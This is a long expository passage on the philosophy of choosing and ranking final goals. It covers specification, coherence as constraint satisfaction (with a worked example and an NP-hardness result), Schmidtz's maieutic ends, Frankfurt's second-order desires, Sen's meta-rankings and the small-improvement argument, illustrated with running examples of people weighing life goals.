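Millgram sees practical induction as a rival to instrumentalism. He compares the instrumentalist's agent to a migrating bird, which can get by with a desire to fly south when winter approaches because its environment barely changes. People move between specialised occupations that did not exist when natural selection shaped their desires, so they have to learn what matters in each. An instrumentalist could reply that Millgram always wanted to understand things and discovered that dismantling arguments was a good means to it. His example doesn't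 rule this out, but it does show that someone can be wrong about a goal's value in a way that only trying it reveals. Marta can act on that without deciding what ultimately makes the goal valuable.

### Revising a goal or only interpreting it

Richardson anticipates a critic who calls his conclusion a "purely verbal victory". The critic grants that people can deliberate about ends, but denies that reason can guide the changes they make. If Ruth's new version of serious research is what she meant all along, she has only discovered her goal. If it isn't, she has replaced one goal with another, and the critic asks what reason she had for the change.

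The answer probably wasn't always there. Two biologists could start with the same vague wish to do serious research and specify it differently, one as running a laboratory and the other as answering a single question, without either being mistaken about what she wanted. Tenenbaum's point about novels and professional duties applies here, since the vague ends don't determine every choice that falls under them. Ruth has therefore added something to her goal, which now excludes the laboratory she would once have counted as a way of achieving it.

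Ruth also had a reason for the addition, because the new version fits her other ends better. A critic may object that this is still instrumentalism, with all of Ruth's ends in place of a single one. The objection has some merit, but her ends are not a fixed standard, because any of them may itself become more definite as she deliberates. The drawback of this flexibility is that several specifications may fit equally well. Ruth can rule out boarding school on grounds of fit, for example, but she can't use fit to choose between four dinners a week and five.

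Some changes of goal go beyond specification. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor, learns more about both the training and the work, and decides that law school looks better. Practising law is not a more definite way of being a doctor, so this person has replaced one end with another. Fit with other ends or practical induction could support the change.

The method has more trouble with bad ends, because good fit is weak evidence that a goal is worth having. A swindler might want to be rich, enjoy deceiving people, and choose friends who admire him for it. His ends support one another, and he could specify each of them to fit the rest even better. Richardson's dissertation also develops a version of the theory from Kant, who held that some ends are obligatory. The swindler's other ends ought to fit an obligatory end. But the case against him would then depend on the argument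 for that end, since his ends fitted together well enough without it.

### Coherence as a sum of weights

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) proposes an exact version of the vague standard that goals should fit together. An agent divides a set of elements, which may be beliefs, actions or goals, into those it accepts and those it rejects. Two elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which the agent satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two that conflict have a negative constraint, which it satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one that maximizes W, the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

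Suppose Ruth has four elements to accept or reject: being a good parent, doing serious research, running the large laboratory, and doing the small project in school hours. She gives the constraints these weights:

| Pair | Relation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and serious research | fit | 3 |
| Small project and serious research | fit | 2 |
| Small project and good parent | fit | 2 |
| Laboratory and good parent | conflict | 4 |
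| Laboratory and small project | conflict | 1 |

She also adds 3 to W for accepting each of her two final goals, since she wants them for their own sake. The maximum score is 18. Of the 16 possible divisions, the best accepts both final goals and the small project and rejects the laboratory. It scores 15 because it violates only the constraint between the laboratory and serious research.

If Ruth leaves out the extra weight for her final goals, two divisions tie for the highest score, with 10 out of 12. One accepts good parenting and the small project and rejects serious research and the laboratory, while the other does the reverse. They tie because swapping everything accepted with everything rejected doesn't change which constraints are satisfied, so opposite divisions always have the same score. Coherence alone therefore cannot distinguish Ruth's goals from their mirror image, much as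 expected utility theory could not distinguish Marta from hers.

Thagard and Verbeurgt therefore favour some elements without guaranteeing their acceptance. For beliefs, they favour the results of observation and experiment, which put the believer in contact with the world. They concede that the equivalent in ethics is less obvious. *Deliberative coherence* (Millgram and Thagard, 1996) extended the approach to choosing plans, and a companion paper, *Inference Plan*, lets some goals have priority for reasons unconnected with coherence. It lists biological needs, social comparison and even indoctrination as sources of priority. The swindler's love of deceit could therefore be given priority as easily as Ruth's love of her children.

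*Inference Plan* also shows how much the outcome depends on these starting priorities. It describes a computer simulation of Howard, a decision theorist with a job offer from Harvard. When his final goals were scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own, all weighted equally, the result was that he should move. When his own comfort and his family's were added as final goals, the result was that he should stay. Most of the weights were guesses, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. The paper also makes a good case that fit can be a reason to adopt a new goal. An academic whose teaching competes with her research might decide to write a book based on her course, which would help both.

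### The cost of finding the best fit

Ruth could check her 16 divisions in an evening. Each new element doubles the number, so 20 elements allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 divisions. Checking one a second without sleep would take her 12 days. A computer can check that many easily, but 100 elements allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ divisions, which no computer could check one by one in any reasonable time.

Probably no method is both fast and always right, even if it avoids checking them all. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of these. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for everything in NP. Nobody has found one, and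 most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof uses MAX CUT, a problem known to be hard. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, the task is to split the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes a goal, and each line becomes a conflict of weight 1. W is then the number of lines between accepted and rejected goals, so anyone who could always find the most coherent division quickly could also solve MAX CUT quickly.

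The choice is not hard when all the constraints can be satisfied at once. The agent can start with one goal it accepts, accept whatever fits it, reject whatever conflicts with it, and continue in the same way. The difficulty comes from conflicts that force the agent to leave some constraint unsatisfied. A good specification can remove such a conflict, which is another reason to specify goals before choosing among them.

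Cherniak's example of checking 140 beliefs for consistency involves the same kind of growth. A supercomputer that would need 20 billion years to check all 140 could check 100 in about a week. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people, while others keep it as an ideal and count someone as more rational the more of her beliefs she checks. Getting closer to the ideal is a less reliable guide for goals, as the shortcuts show.

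The simplest shortcut is to take the elements one at a time, accepting or rejecting each, whichever adds more weight. If Ruth considers good parenting, then serious research, then the laboratory, then the small project, she reaches the best division. If she starts with research and the laboratory, she accepts both. Accepting good parenting would then add 3, but rejecting it would add 4 because it conflicts with the laboratory. She rejects it, then rejects the small project, and ends with a score of 13. Thagard and Verbeurgt suspect that people often reason somewhat like this because their attention and memory are limited, but they say psychologists would need to test this.

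Ruth can't improve her result by changing one decision at a time, because each such change to the laboratory plan lowers its score. She would have to change three decisions together. Starting again from a different random division might lead her to a better one, but she wouldn't know whether it was the best unless she had checked every division.

Better methods exist for computers. One, which Thagard and Verbeurgt adapted from work on MAX CUT, guarantees an average score of at least 87.8 per cent of the highest possible. They also used artificial neural networks, which lack such a guarantee but gave equivalent results, apart from ties, on the examples they compared. Verbeurgt, in *Approximation of some AI problems*, describes such methods as accepting a lower-quality solution to keep the computation manageable. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) reported that computers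 can solve the problem exactly at useful sizes and approximately at larger ones. These results don't show that people's minds work this way, and van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, find conceptual confusions in Thagard and Verbeurgt's attempt to explain human reasoning.

An approximate plan can also come close to the best plan in total weight and still be seriously wrong about what Ruth should do. Her laboratory plan scores 13 out of a possible 15, or 87 per cent of the best, but it rejects being a good parent. She should at least check which goals an approximate plan rejects, and be suspicious if she was sure about one of them.

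The model also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more goals. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that it handles only constraints between pairs of elements, and that constraints on three or more are much harder to compute. Any two of Marta's original goals for the novel, the cello and Portuguese would fit into her week, but all three would not, so the model would record no conflict among them.

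*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* suggests dealing with larger problems in stages or levels. If Marta had 20 possible commitments, she could sort them into four groups of five and find the best division of each. She would check 4 × 32 = 128 divisions instead of more than a million. She would miss any conflict between commitments in different groups, so she should group commitments that compete for the same hours.

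## Reasons for acquiring a final goal

Specification and coherence both start from goals that an agent already has. They offer little to a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life, though she probably needs a final goal more than most people do. Schmidtz describes such a person in *Choosing Ends* (1994). Kate wants a career before she wants any particular one. She decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school. The work may bring her prestige, but she also pursues it for its own sake. An instrumentalist would say she could have had no reason to adopt this final goal. Schmidtz thinks her wish to settle on a career gave her a reason.

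Schmidtz calls that wish a maieutic end, meaning an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The word refers to midwifery, because Socrates supposedly helped students give birth to knowledge they already had in some unformed way. Choosing a subject at university and finding someone to marry are also maieutic ends. Schmidtz notes that students can be anxious before they choose a subject. Some have little idea what they want, but feel better once they have settled on something.

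Kate's maieutic end, her teenage wish to settle on a career, disappears once she chooses surgery, but her goal of being a surgeon remains. Someone who runs two miles for exercise, by contrast, is pursuing exercise throughout the run. Kate's goal also does not depend on her earlier wish as a means depends on its end. If she had taken up surgery only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige.

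### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. Surgery can therefore be a final end for Kate even if she chose it in order to have a career, which seems to make it only a means. Schmidtz uses his own writing as an example. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because he knew it would help him get a job at a research university, but it doesn't follow that he now writes for the sake of his job. He finds it implausible that his desire to write would have to end when he retires.

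The philosopher Scott MacDonald raised a subtler objection to Schmidtz's view. People who choose something as a final end presumably do so because they take it to be good in itself, which is also why they pursue it, so their reasons for choosing it and for pursuing it must be the same. Schmidtz replies that this is a question about human psychology, which no definition can settle. A student torn between several subjects may expect that she would come to see philosophy as good in itself if she studied it. That expectation can be her reason for choosing philosophy before she sees it that way.

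The reply works, but it means accepting that philosophy is not yet a final end for the student on the day she enrols. She has chosen a course of action that she expects to give her a final end. Schmidtz more or less accepts this, since he says that people often settle on an end by getting into the habit of aiming at it, as they gradually come to love someone. "Choosing a final end" is therefore shorthand for a gradual process.

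A critic could also say that Kate never stops valuing having a career, so her old wish for one must still motivate her. Schmidtz distinguishes what a person values from what she pursues. He always values his car, but if its parking brake fails on a hill, he also pursues it until he has secured it. Similarly, Kate can value having a career for forty years without trying to get one during that time.

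Schmidtz claims only that Kate's choice was rational. He leaves open whether there is any reason to value surgery as an end in itself. He extends the point to goals that people never chose. Suppose Kate simply becomes captivated by jazz guitar one summer. She has made no choice to assess, but her new end is still rational in a sense if acquiring it served an end she had at the time.

Suppose Marta drew up her list because she wanted something in her life besides work. Then she had a maieutic end, which gives her a reason to adopt at least one of her five goals. It doesn't yet rank them, because the cello would satisfy that end just as well as Portuguese.

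### From survival to a closed circle

Kate's wish to settle on a career may itself need a reason. Schmidtz suggests that all such wishes are ways of pursuing one overarching maieutic end, finding something to live for. He then builds three models, which differ in what the agent must take as given. In the table, each arrow means that having, choosing or pursuing the item on its left serves the item on its right.

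| What the agent takes as given | Chain of support |
|---|---|
| Finding something to live for | surgery → settling on a career → something to live for |
| Survival | surgery → settling on a career → something to live for → survival |
| Nothing, once the circle is complete | surgery → settling on a career → something to live for → survival → surgery |

If Kate's goal of finding something to live for is taken as given, she can justify adopting surgery as a final goal, but she can't explain why she should want anything to live for. Schmidtz answers that having something to live for strengthens people's will to live, which improves their chances of survival. The justification can naturally stop at survival, because evolution has given nearly everyone the desire to survive.

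He has two reasons for going further. First, the biological fact that Kate wants to survive doesn't show that she has reason to want it, so that end would remain unjustified. Second, the desire to survive varies in strength, partly because of what people choose, and it will weaken if they find nothing to live for. People have reason to prevent this. Ulysses, for example, would not mind if the Sirens took away his taste for broccoli, but he has himself tied to the mast if he expects them to take away his desire to live.

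In the last model, therefore, the goals Kate has acquired justify her survival. She wanted to live before she had any reason to, but now she wants to live partly so that she can operate on patients, raise her children and do whatever else she has come to care about. Each end in the model has a rationale, and the chain of rationales leads back to survival, the end she started with.

### Whether the circle holds anything up

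Schmidtz says the circle isn't vicious, because its links have empirical content. Whether a career gives people something to live for, and whether that helps them survive, are matters of fact. He also argues that someone who has justified every link has justified the whole chain, so no further question about the chain remains. He thinks philosophers go wrong by picturing a starting point as the foundation of a building, which has to stay in place. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which has served its purpose once the rocket leaves it.

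As a history, the story is not circular, because no step relies on a later one. At fifteen Kate instinctively wants to live, at twenty she chooses surgery, and at forty she wants to live partly because of her work. Her choice at twenty does not become irrational when the instinct behind it changes, just as buying a pram does not become foolish once the child can walk.

The circle is less convincing as an argument that Kate's goals are worth having. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes arguments that people have reasons to take the means to their ends only if the ends are worth pursuing. If that is right, showing that A serves B and B serves A does not give anyone a reason to pursue either. The circle has the same weakness as the swindler's well-fitted ends, because the Count of Monte Cristo's goals form one too. Revenge gives him something to live for, which keeps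 him alive, and he needs to be alive to take revenge.

The circle also has a gap. Choosing surgery serves Kate's wish for a career, whereas survival serves her pursuit of surgery, so the chain starts from the choice of an end and returns to its pursuit. No link gives her a reason for the pursuit, because surgery is a final end. This is consistent with his modest claim that people can be rational in choosing final ends. But the model has "no loose ends", as he puts it, only if it has to account for the choice of ends and not for their pursuit.

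The link to survival is also weak in many lives. Marta will probably live just as long without the cello, and Schmidtz himself notes that some pursuits do nothing for survival. He allows that other desires could start the process, such as wanting to be happy or to avoid boredom. Someone who wants to be happy has to care about other things for their own sake, because otherwise achieving them wouldn't make her happy. That route seems to fit Marta better, but it depends on her already wanting happiness or dreading boredom. Schmidtz accepts that his argument doesn't work for a person who has no such desire.

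### The usefulness of caring about something

Harry Frankfurt reached similar conclusions by asking what final ends do for the people who have them. *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt 2009, first published in 1992) starts from the familiar view that something is useful when it is a means to a desirable end outside itself. On that view, calling a final end useful seems odd. Landau observes in *The Paradox of the End* that people hope reaching their ends will improve their condition, and feel happier the closer they get. It is natural to conclude that the value of an end lies entirely in reaching it.

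In a later lecture, *Some Mysteries of Love* (Frankfurt, 2000), he argues that this leaves out the value of having the end in the first place. A person with no final ends has nothing worthwhile to do, because she has nothing for any means to lead to. She would be dreadfully bored. As boredom deepens, a person loses focus and stops noticing distinctions, until she tends to fall asleep. Frankfurt sees the urge to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation, because it is an urge to keep one's mind active.

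He concludes that final ends are "instrumentally valuable just because they are terminally valuable". Only something that Marta cares about for its own sake can give her worthwhile things to do, so having such an end is useful to her. An end can have both kinds of value. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) reports a claim, defended by Christine Korsgaard and others, that a thing can be valuable for its own sake even if that value does not come from its internal properties. On that view, Marta could value the cello for its own sake even if part of its value came from its place in her life.

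The value of having an end can differ greatly from the value of achieving it. Schmidtz quotes an example from Frankfurt's 1992 essay in which a person could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. A life spent doing that would have less meaning than one spent on a smaller good that took complex and varied work. This makes Marta's test of imagining the finished novel on her desk look less decisive. With the novel finished, she would have what she was aiming at but would lose ten hours a week of worthwhile activity. She may want to have a novel to write even if she does not want to type for its own sake.

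Frankfurt also argued that a person can't choose her final ends unless she already cares about some things, because otherwise she has no basis for asking what else she should care about. Schmidtz agrees that people need a fairly stable starting point, and he finds one in ends that nobody chooses, such as surviving and being good at what one does. People need a reason to reject such ends but not to keep them. This helps a limited agent such as Marta, who can compare the cello with running without first justifying her wish to be competent. Her starting point may shift over the years, since her choices will also shape her character.

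Frankfurt and Schmidtz disagree about how much choice people have in acquiring final goals. Frankfurt uses "love" for a selfless concern for the good of something particular, such as a person, a country or an ideal. He holds that love is the source of final ends and that people cannot love something just by deciding to. He considers the hope that reason might require particular final ends illusory. In his view, a person can assess a love only by what her other loves demand. Fermandois (2021), in *Harry Frankfurt, el amor y la vida buena*, examines Frankfurt's reasons for thinking that no one can answer how to live well without arguing in a circle. Frankfurt treats this circularity as a reason to give up on a systematic answer, while Schmidtz accepts the circularity in his own account.

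Frankfurt's account also gives limited beings a reason to be selective about what they love. An all-powerful God could safely love everything, because nothing could happen to him. Human beings suffer when what they love does badly, so they have to be careful about what they come to love, which is harder because they can't control it directly. If Marta expects a year of coaching to leave her devoted to twelve children and their Saturday results, she should think about that before September, while she can still decide whether to start.

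### Comparing prospective ends

Kate could have become an astronaut or a jazz guitarist instead of a surgeon, and either would have satisfied her wish to settle on a career. Schmidtz compares these options by the overarching end, because a person can have more or less to live for. He doesn't offer a procedure for choosing ends. He thinks advice about choosing them is like "buy low and sell high", which describes what a successful investor does but doesn't identify which shares to buy.

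Schmidtz looks first for a sense of importance. An end gives someone something to live for to the extent that pursuing it makes her feel she is doing something important. A more important end may still give her less to live for. Schmidtz grants that ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, but a person may feel useful on the football field and merely overwhelmed by world hunger. Someone with two goals who adds more may also end up with less to live for, because she races between half-hearted projects.

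A person's sense that what she does is important can grow when other people depend on it. A good end should also suit her abilities. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends describe her playing as intolerable, and she comes to see that it will never draw on her talents as surgery does. A good end should also be hard enough to hold people's interest, but not so hard that it defeats them. People who build model ships want beautiful ships, but they would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble.

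The feeling that a goal is important can mislead. Schmidtz imagines a chess grand master who is completely satisfied with his life because chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. He may have less to live for than he could have had, and if he tires of chess he will have nothing. Schmidtz also says outsiders should be slow to judge such cases. The mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, had no home, job or hobbies, but published about fifteen hundred papers. Bob, who wants to be high on drugs for its own sake, is easier to judge. His goal would damage his ability to pursue or care about anything else, and nobody could depend on him.

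Marta could apply these considerations by asking of each goal whether it would feel important, whether anyone would depend on her, whether she could become good at it, whether it would stay challenging, and how it would affect her capacity for other things. At five minutes a question, she could go through all five goals in just over two hours. Coaching would probably do well, since the children would depend on her and she could learn the job in a season. The cello would do badly if she turned out to have no musical ability. The novel and Portuguese might still tie, because Schmidtz gives no rule for weighing importance against competence.

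Schmidtz's standard is mostly subjective, which makes it easy for Marta to apply but limits what she can learn from it. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, holds that meaning also depends on whether an activity is worth a person's attachment. Schmidtz can criticise the grand master for becoming unable to care about other things. But if someone kept all her other capacities and was passionately devoted to something trivial, Wolf could object to the triviality, while Schmidtz would have to show that the devotion left her worse off. He could say that she might have found more to live for elsewhere, though this will not always be true.

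When the comparison is inconclusive, Schmidtz recommends picking one option and pursuing it. Comparisons of ordinary means can be inconclusive too. Bob may find no car that is clearly best for his purposes, but after enough weeks without one, he does better to buy any of the cars he was considering. Kate can likewise pick a career in the hope of growing into it, and as she does, she will acquire more definite standards for later choices. The grand master's case suggests some caution in judging the result. If people tend to grow into whatever they pick, Marta's contentment with the cello in five years would be weak evidence that she was right to prefer it to Portuguese.

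### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose someone offers Marta £10,000 if she loves the cello for its own sake by the end of the year. She now has a reason to try to love it. But the money hardly makes the cello more worth loving, and she couldn't cite it to explain what is good about playing. Philosophers call a benefit like this the wrong kind of reason for an attitude, because it comes from having the attitude and has nothing to do with the attitude's object.

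Schmidtz and Frankfurt seem open to the same complaint. They show that it is good for Kate to care about something, but this is true whatever she cares about, even counting blades of grass. Schmidtz's example of his own writing is especially close to the eccentric's offer, since an academic job rewards him for loving to write but doesn't show that writing is worth loving.

The best reply starts from Kate's actions, such as going to medical school and spending her evenings on anatomy. Benefits are a legitimate kind of reason for actions. If these actions will probably lead her to care about surgery, and caring about it will do her good, she has a reason to take them. The objector can accept this and still deny that Kate has a reason for the caring itself. Schmidtz need not disagree, because he claimed only that her choice was rational.

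A harder version of the objection is that the benefit of having a final goal will keep Kate from valuing it for its own sake. Her wish for a career ends once she has one, but her wish for something to live for may never end, since she could always have more. She may go on pursuing surgery, and even loving her husband, to satisfy that wish. Frankfurt considers a man who tells a woman that loving her is what makes his life worth living. She is unlikely to conclude that he is using her. Loving her can make his life worth living only if he cares about her for her own sake, so he can't get this benefit by aiming at it.

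Schmidtz supports the same conclusion with a sadder case. If Kate's husband died in a car accident, her devotion to him would no longer give her someone to live for. If her devotion were only a means to that end, she would have reason to drop it at once and look for another husband. She wouldn't do this, and for a long time she probably couldn't. Her grief would show that she cared about him for his own sake, even if loneliness first led her to look for a husband.

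This answers the charge that final ends acquired for their benefits must be fake. It does not answer the objection about counting grass, because a person could be sincerely devoted to that. Part of the resistance to the example comes from doubt that anyone could become devoted to counting grass by reflecting on the benefits of devotion. Kate started looking because she wanted something to live for, but something about surgery then had to hold her attention, such as the difficulty of the work or the patients who recovered. Those are the right kind of reason, if they are reasons at all, and they do not come from her maieutic end. An instrumentalist will say that they appeal to desires she already had, perhaps to be good at something or to be needed. Someone who thinks that healing people is worthwhile in itself will say that she came to see its value. Schmidtz's account is compatible with both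 views.

Marta would therefore be unwise to rank her goals only by how much good it would do her to care about each. She can use that ranking to see which goals are worth trying to care about. If the cello ranks first because of the eccentric's offer, she can start lessons in January and practise seven hours a week. By the end of June she would have practised for about 180 hours, and if nothing in the playing had held her interest, a larger offer probably wouldn't make her care about it.

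## Rankings of rankings, and goals with no common measure

Even if Marta knows which goals are worth caring about, she still has to put them in order. Her ranking must be transitive, which rules out cycles, but sensible reasons do not guarantee this. For example, she could end up with a cycle if she compares three goals on achievement, company and usefulness, and puts one goal ahead of another when it does better on two of those criteria.

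| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | novel | cello | Portuguese |
| Company | cello | Portuguese | novel |
| Usefulness | Portuguese | novel | cello |

Marta prefers the novel to the cello, the cello to Portuguese, and Portuguese to the novel. Nurmi (2014) argues in *Are We Done with Preference Rankings?* that intransitive preferences may rest on quite reasonable considerations, and Marta's seem to. But her preferences are not a ranking, because no goal is at the top.

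A ranking may still have gaps, which differ from ties. If the novel and the cello were tied, anything Marta preferred to the cello would also have to rank above the novel, but this need not hold if there is a gap between them.

### Preferences about preferences

An agent might rank her goals by her attitudes to her own desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Frankfurt proposed that people differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. He compared two drug addicts who each want both to take the drug and to refrain from taking it. One hates his addiction and wants the desire to refrain to move him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire moves him.

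A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them, but does not want to take it. The unwilling addict, by contrast, wants a particular desire to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt calls this attitude a second-order volition. If Marta wants both to write and to watch television, and wants her desire to write to determine how she spends her evenings, she has a second-order volition that puts writing first.

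Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. He calls them evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey brought the idea into decision theory in "Preference among Preferences", which opened The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. Jeffrey treated "I prefer smoking to abstaining" as a statement about the world, which a person can want to be true or false like any other. A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer having the opposite preference. In symbols, with S for smoking, A for abstaining and ≻ for "is preferred to":

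S ≻ A, and (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

The two preferences do not contradict each other, because one is between actions and the other is between states of mind. They are still hard to combine in a rational person. If the smoker expects to do whatever he prefers, preferring to abstain would lead him to abstain, which he ranks below smoking. He can't appeal to his health, because he should already have counted it when he ranked smoking first. He might still care about his preference for smoking apart from what it makes him do, for instance because he is ashamed of it. Or S ≻ A might record only the strength of his craving, not his considered view.

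It is also unclear what a second-order preference gives someone reason to do. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that such preferences bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order preferences, and rejects the view that they override first-order preferences. On the paper's account, the smoker's wish to lose his taste for cigarettes gives him a reason to join a support group, but it gives him a reason to refuse tonight's cigarette only if refusing would weaken that taste. If Marta prefers television but wishes she preferred the cello, she has a reason to try to change her tastes, but not yet a reason to put the cello first.

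The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), generalised from single preferences to whole orderings. Economists often used one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare and choices, and Sen thought that anyone who really had only one would be "a bit of a fool". He distinguished self-interest from sympathy and commitment. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) places this distinction at the centre of his argument. You act from sympathy if you want to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel ill. You act from commitment if it does not make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it.

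Sen suggested that a person can rank her possible orderings, and called the result a meta-ranking. One of his examples is somebody who wishes he liked vegetarian food more. His own ordering puts meat first, but he ranks it below an ordering that puts vegetables first. A meta-ranking also allows for degrees. Marta might have one ordering by enjoyment, which puts running first, another by how much good she would do, which puts coaching first, and a third that she actually follows. If she judges the third better than the first and worse than the second, she can improve on it without fully adopting the second.

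A full meta-ranking would take far more work than the ranking it is supposed to guide. Marta needs at most seven comparisons to rank her five goals, but sorting their 120 possible orderings may take 661 or more. At a minute each, that would take her at least 11 hours. Sen's examples only require comparing three or four orderings, which she could do in an evening.

Second-order preferences can also concern what a choice reveals. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, gives the example of a wife who is upset that her husband hasn't done the dishes. She didn't ask him to, because she thinks he should want to do them. In Ji's model, an evaluator values a choice both for its outcome and for showing that the chooser preferred that outcome to everything else available. Marta might care more about an hour's practice if she had turned down a party for it than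 if she had nothing else to do.

### One more desire

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt's account. Suppose Marta wants to write, wants to watch television, and wants the first desire to win. Her second-order desire is still only another desire, and adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why it should decide between the other two. She could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

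Frankfurt had anticipated the danger of an endless series. He argued that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question about them remains. Watson found this either arbitrary or damaging to the theory. If "decisive" means only that she refuses to go on asking, she has stopped without a reason. If the commitment itself has authority, she could commit herself directly to writing and would not need the second-order desire.

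Scanlon notes that Frankfurt asked a similar question about higher-order attitudes in his later articles. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared the decisive person to someone checking a sum. She adds the figures again, gets the same answer, and stops because she expects further checks to agree. Stopping isn't arbitrary, even though she could have continued. This is a good answer for a limited agent, who must stop somewhere. It explains why Marta may stop examining a desire, but not why the desire had authority. A sum has a correct answer that repeated checks tend to reveal, but if Marta finds on five evenings in a row that she wants to want the novel, she may have learned only that the wish is persistent.

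Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent's face with his racquet without seeing any value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. People usually first ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only then want the corresponding desire to move them. On this view, Marta would rank writing above television because she thought it more worthwhile, and her second-order volition would follow from that judgement.

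This seems the more natural order, since few people settle their plans by inspecting their desires. But it makes the ranking depend on Marta's judgements of worth, which Hume would have called calm desires. Watson also admits that a desire can temporarily influence what someone judges to be good. Marta could guard against this by ranking her goals once after a concert and again after a dull day at work, and distrusting the rank of any goal that moved.

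Charles Taylor's essay "Responsibility for Self", in the same collection, describes judgements of worth that differ from weighing one pleasure against another. Someone who puts off lunch to swim does so only because the two clash, and she would happily have both. Someone who resists running away because it would be cowardly would reject it even if it conflicted with nothing else she wanted to do. Marta may therefore rank a goal lower because she thinks it unworthy of her, however few hours it takes.

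### The properties an agent has in mind

Marta's ranking also depends on what she happens to be thinking about. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) model this dependence. Each option has various properties, but only some motivate the agent at a given time. Their example is a person who cares about rich food until he has gallstones, and then about whether food is healthy.

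Let M be the set of properties that motivate the agent at the moment, and let M(x) be the properties in M that option x has. The agent has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes x at least as well as y exactly when M(x) ranks at least as high as M(y). The weighing relation stays fixed, and her preferences change when M does.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not and healthy or not. Suppose the agent ranks the combinations from best to worst: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. With both properties in mind, she prefers the cake that is only healthy to the one that is only sweet. If she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one. If she thinks about neither property, she is indifferent among all four.

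They prove that an agent's preferences have this form if two conditions hold. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Second, when a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it does not change. They also assume that whenever two sets of motivating properties are possible for her, the set of properties common to both is possible too.

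Suppose Marta has been thinking about which goals would leave something lasting behind. Only the novel would, so she ranks it above the cello. Then she hears about the Thursday beginners and starts to think about company, which only the cello would provide. If she weighs company above a lasting result, the cello moves ahead. The ranking changes because her attention has shifted. She may have known all along that people play music together, and her view of how much company matters is the same as before.

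In this model, a small attention span also limits a ranking. If at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, an option can have only 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so her ranking has at most eight levels. If she ranks ten goals, at least two must tie, though the tie might disappear if she considered a fourth property. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that applied decision theorists already use a similar method, multi-attribute utility theory, which represents an option as a list of its relevant properties. Marta could write such a list on paper to keep more properties in view.

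To criticise a ranking that changes with attention, Dietrich and List suggest asking whether the properties that motivate an agent are the ones that ought to, and whether she weighs them in an acceptable way. Both questions require a standard from outside the model. Kim's conclusion in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* is more radical. He thinks evidence that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them seriously challenges the demand that all of a person's beliefs and desires cohere.

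The weighing relation may have gaps as well. Suppose Marta has no view on how company compares with a lasting result. She would rank the novel first if she thought only about lasting results, and the cello first if she thought only about company. When she considers both, she has no ranking of the novel and the cello. If she does rank them quickly and confidently, it may be only because she has left out one of these considerations.

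### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers often call two goals incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. In the main argument that such goals exist, Joseph Raz, Ronald de Sousa and others imagine a small improvement to one of them. Suppose Marta has thought hard about the novel and the cello, and the music teacher then offers her £60 off a year's lessons.

1. The novel is not better than the cello, and the cello is not better than the novel.
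2. The cello with £60 off is better than the cello at full price.
3. The cello with £60 off is not better than the novel.
4. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. So the novel and the cello are not equally good.

If the goals were equally good, the discount would put the cello ahead by premises 2 and 4, which contradicts premise 3. The argument is valid, and premises 2 and 4 are hard to reject. Premises 1 and 3 are more doubtful because they are based on Marta finding neither goal better, which has several possible explanations.

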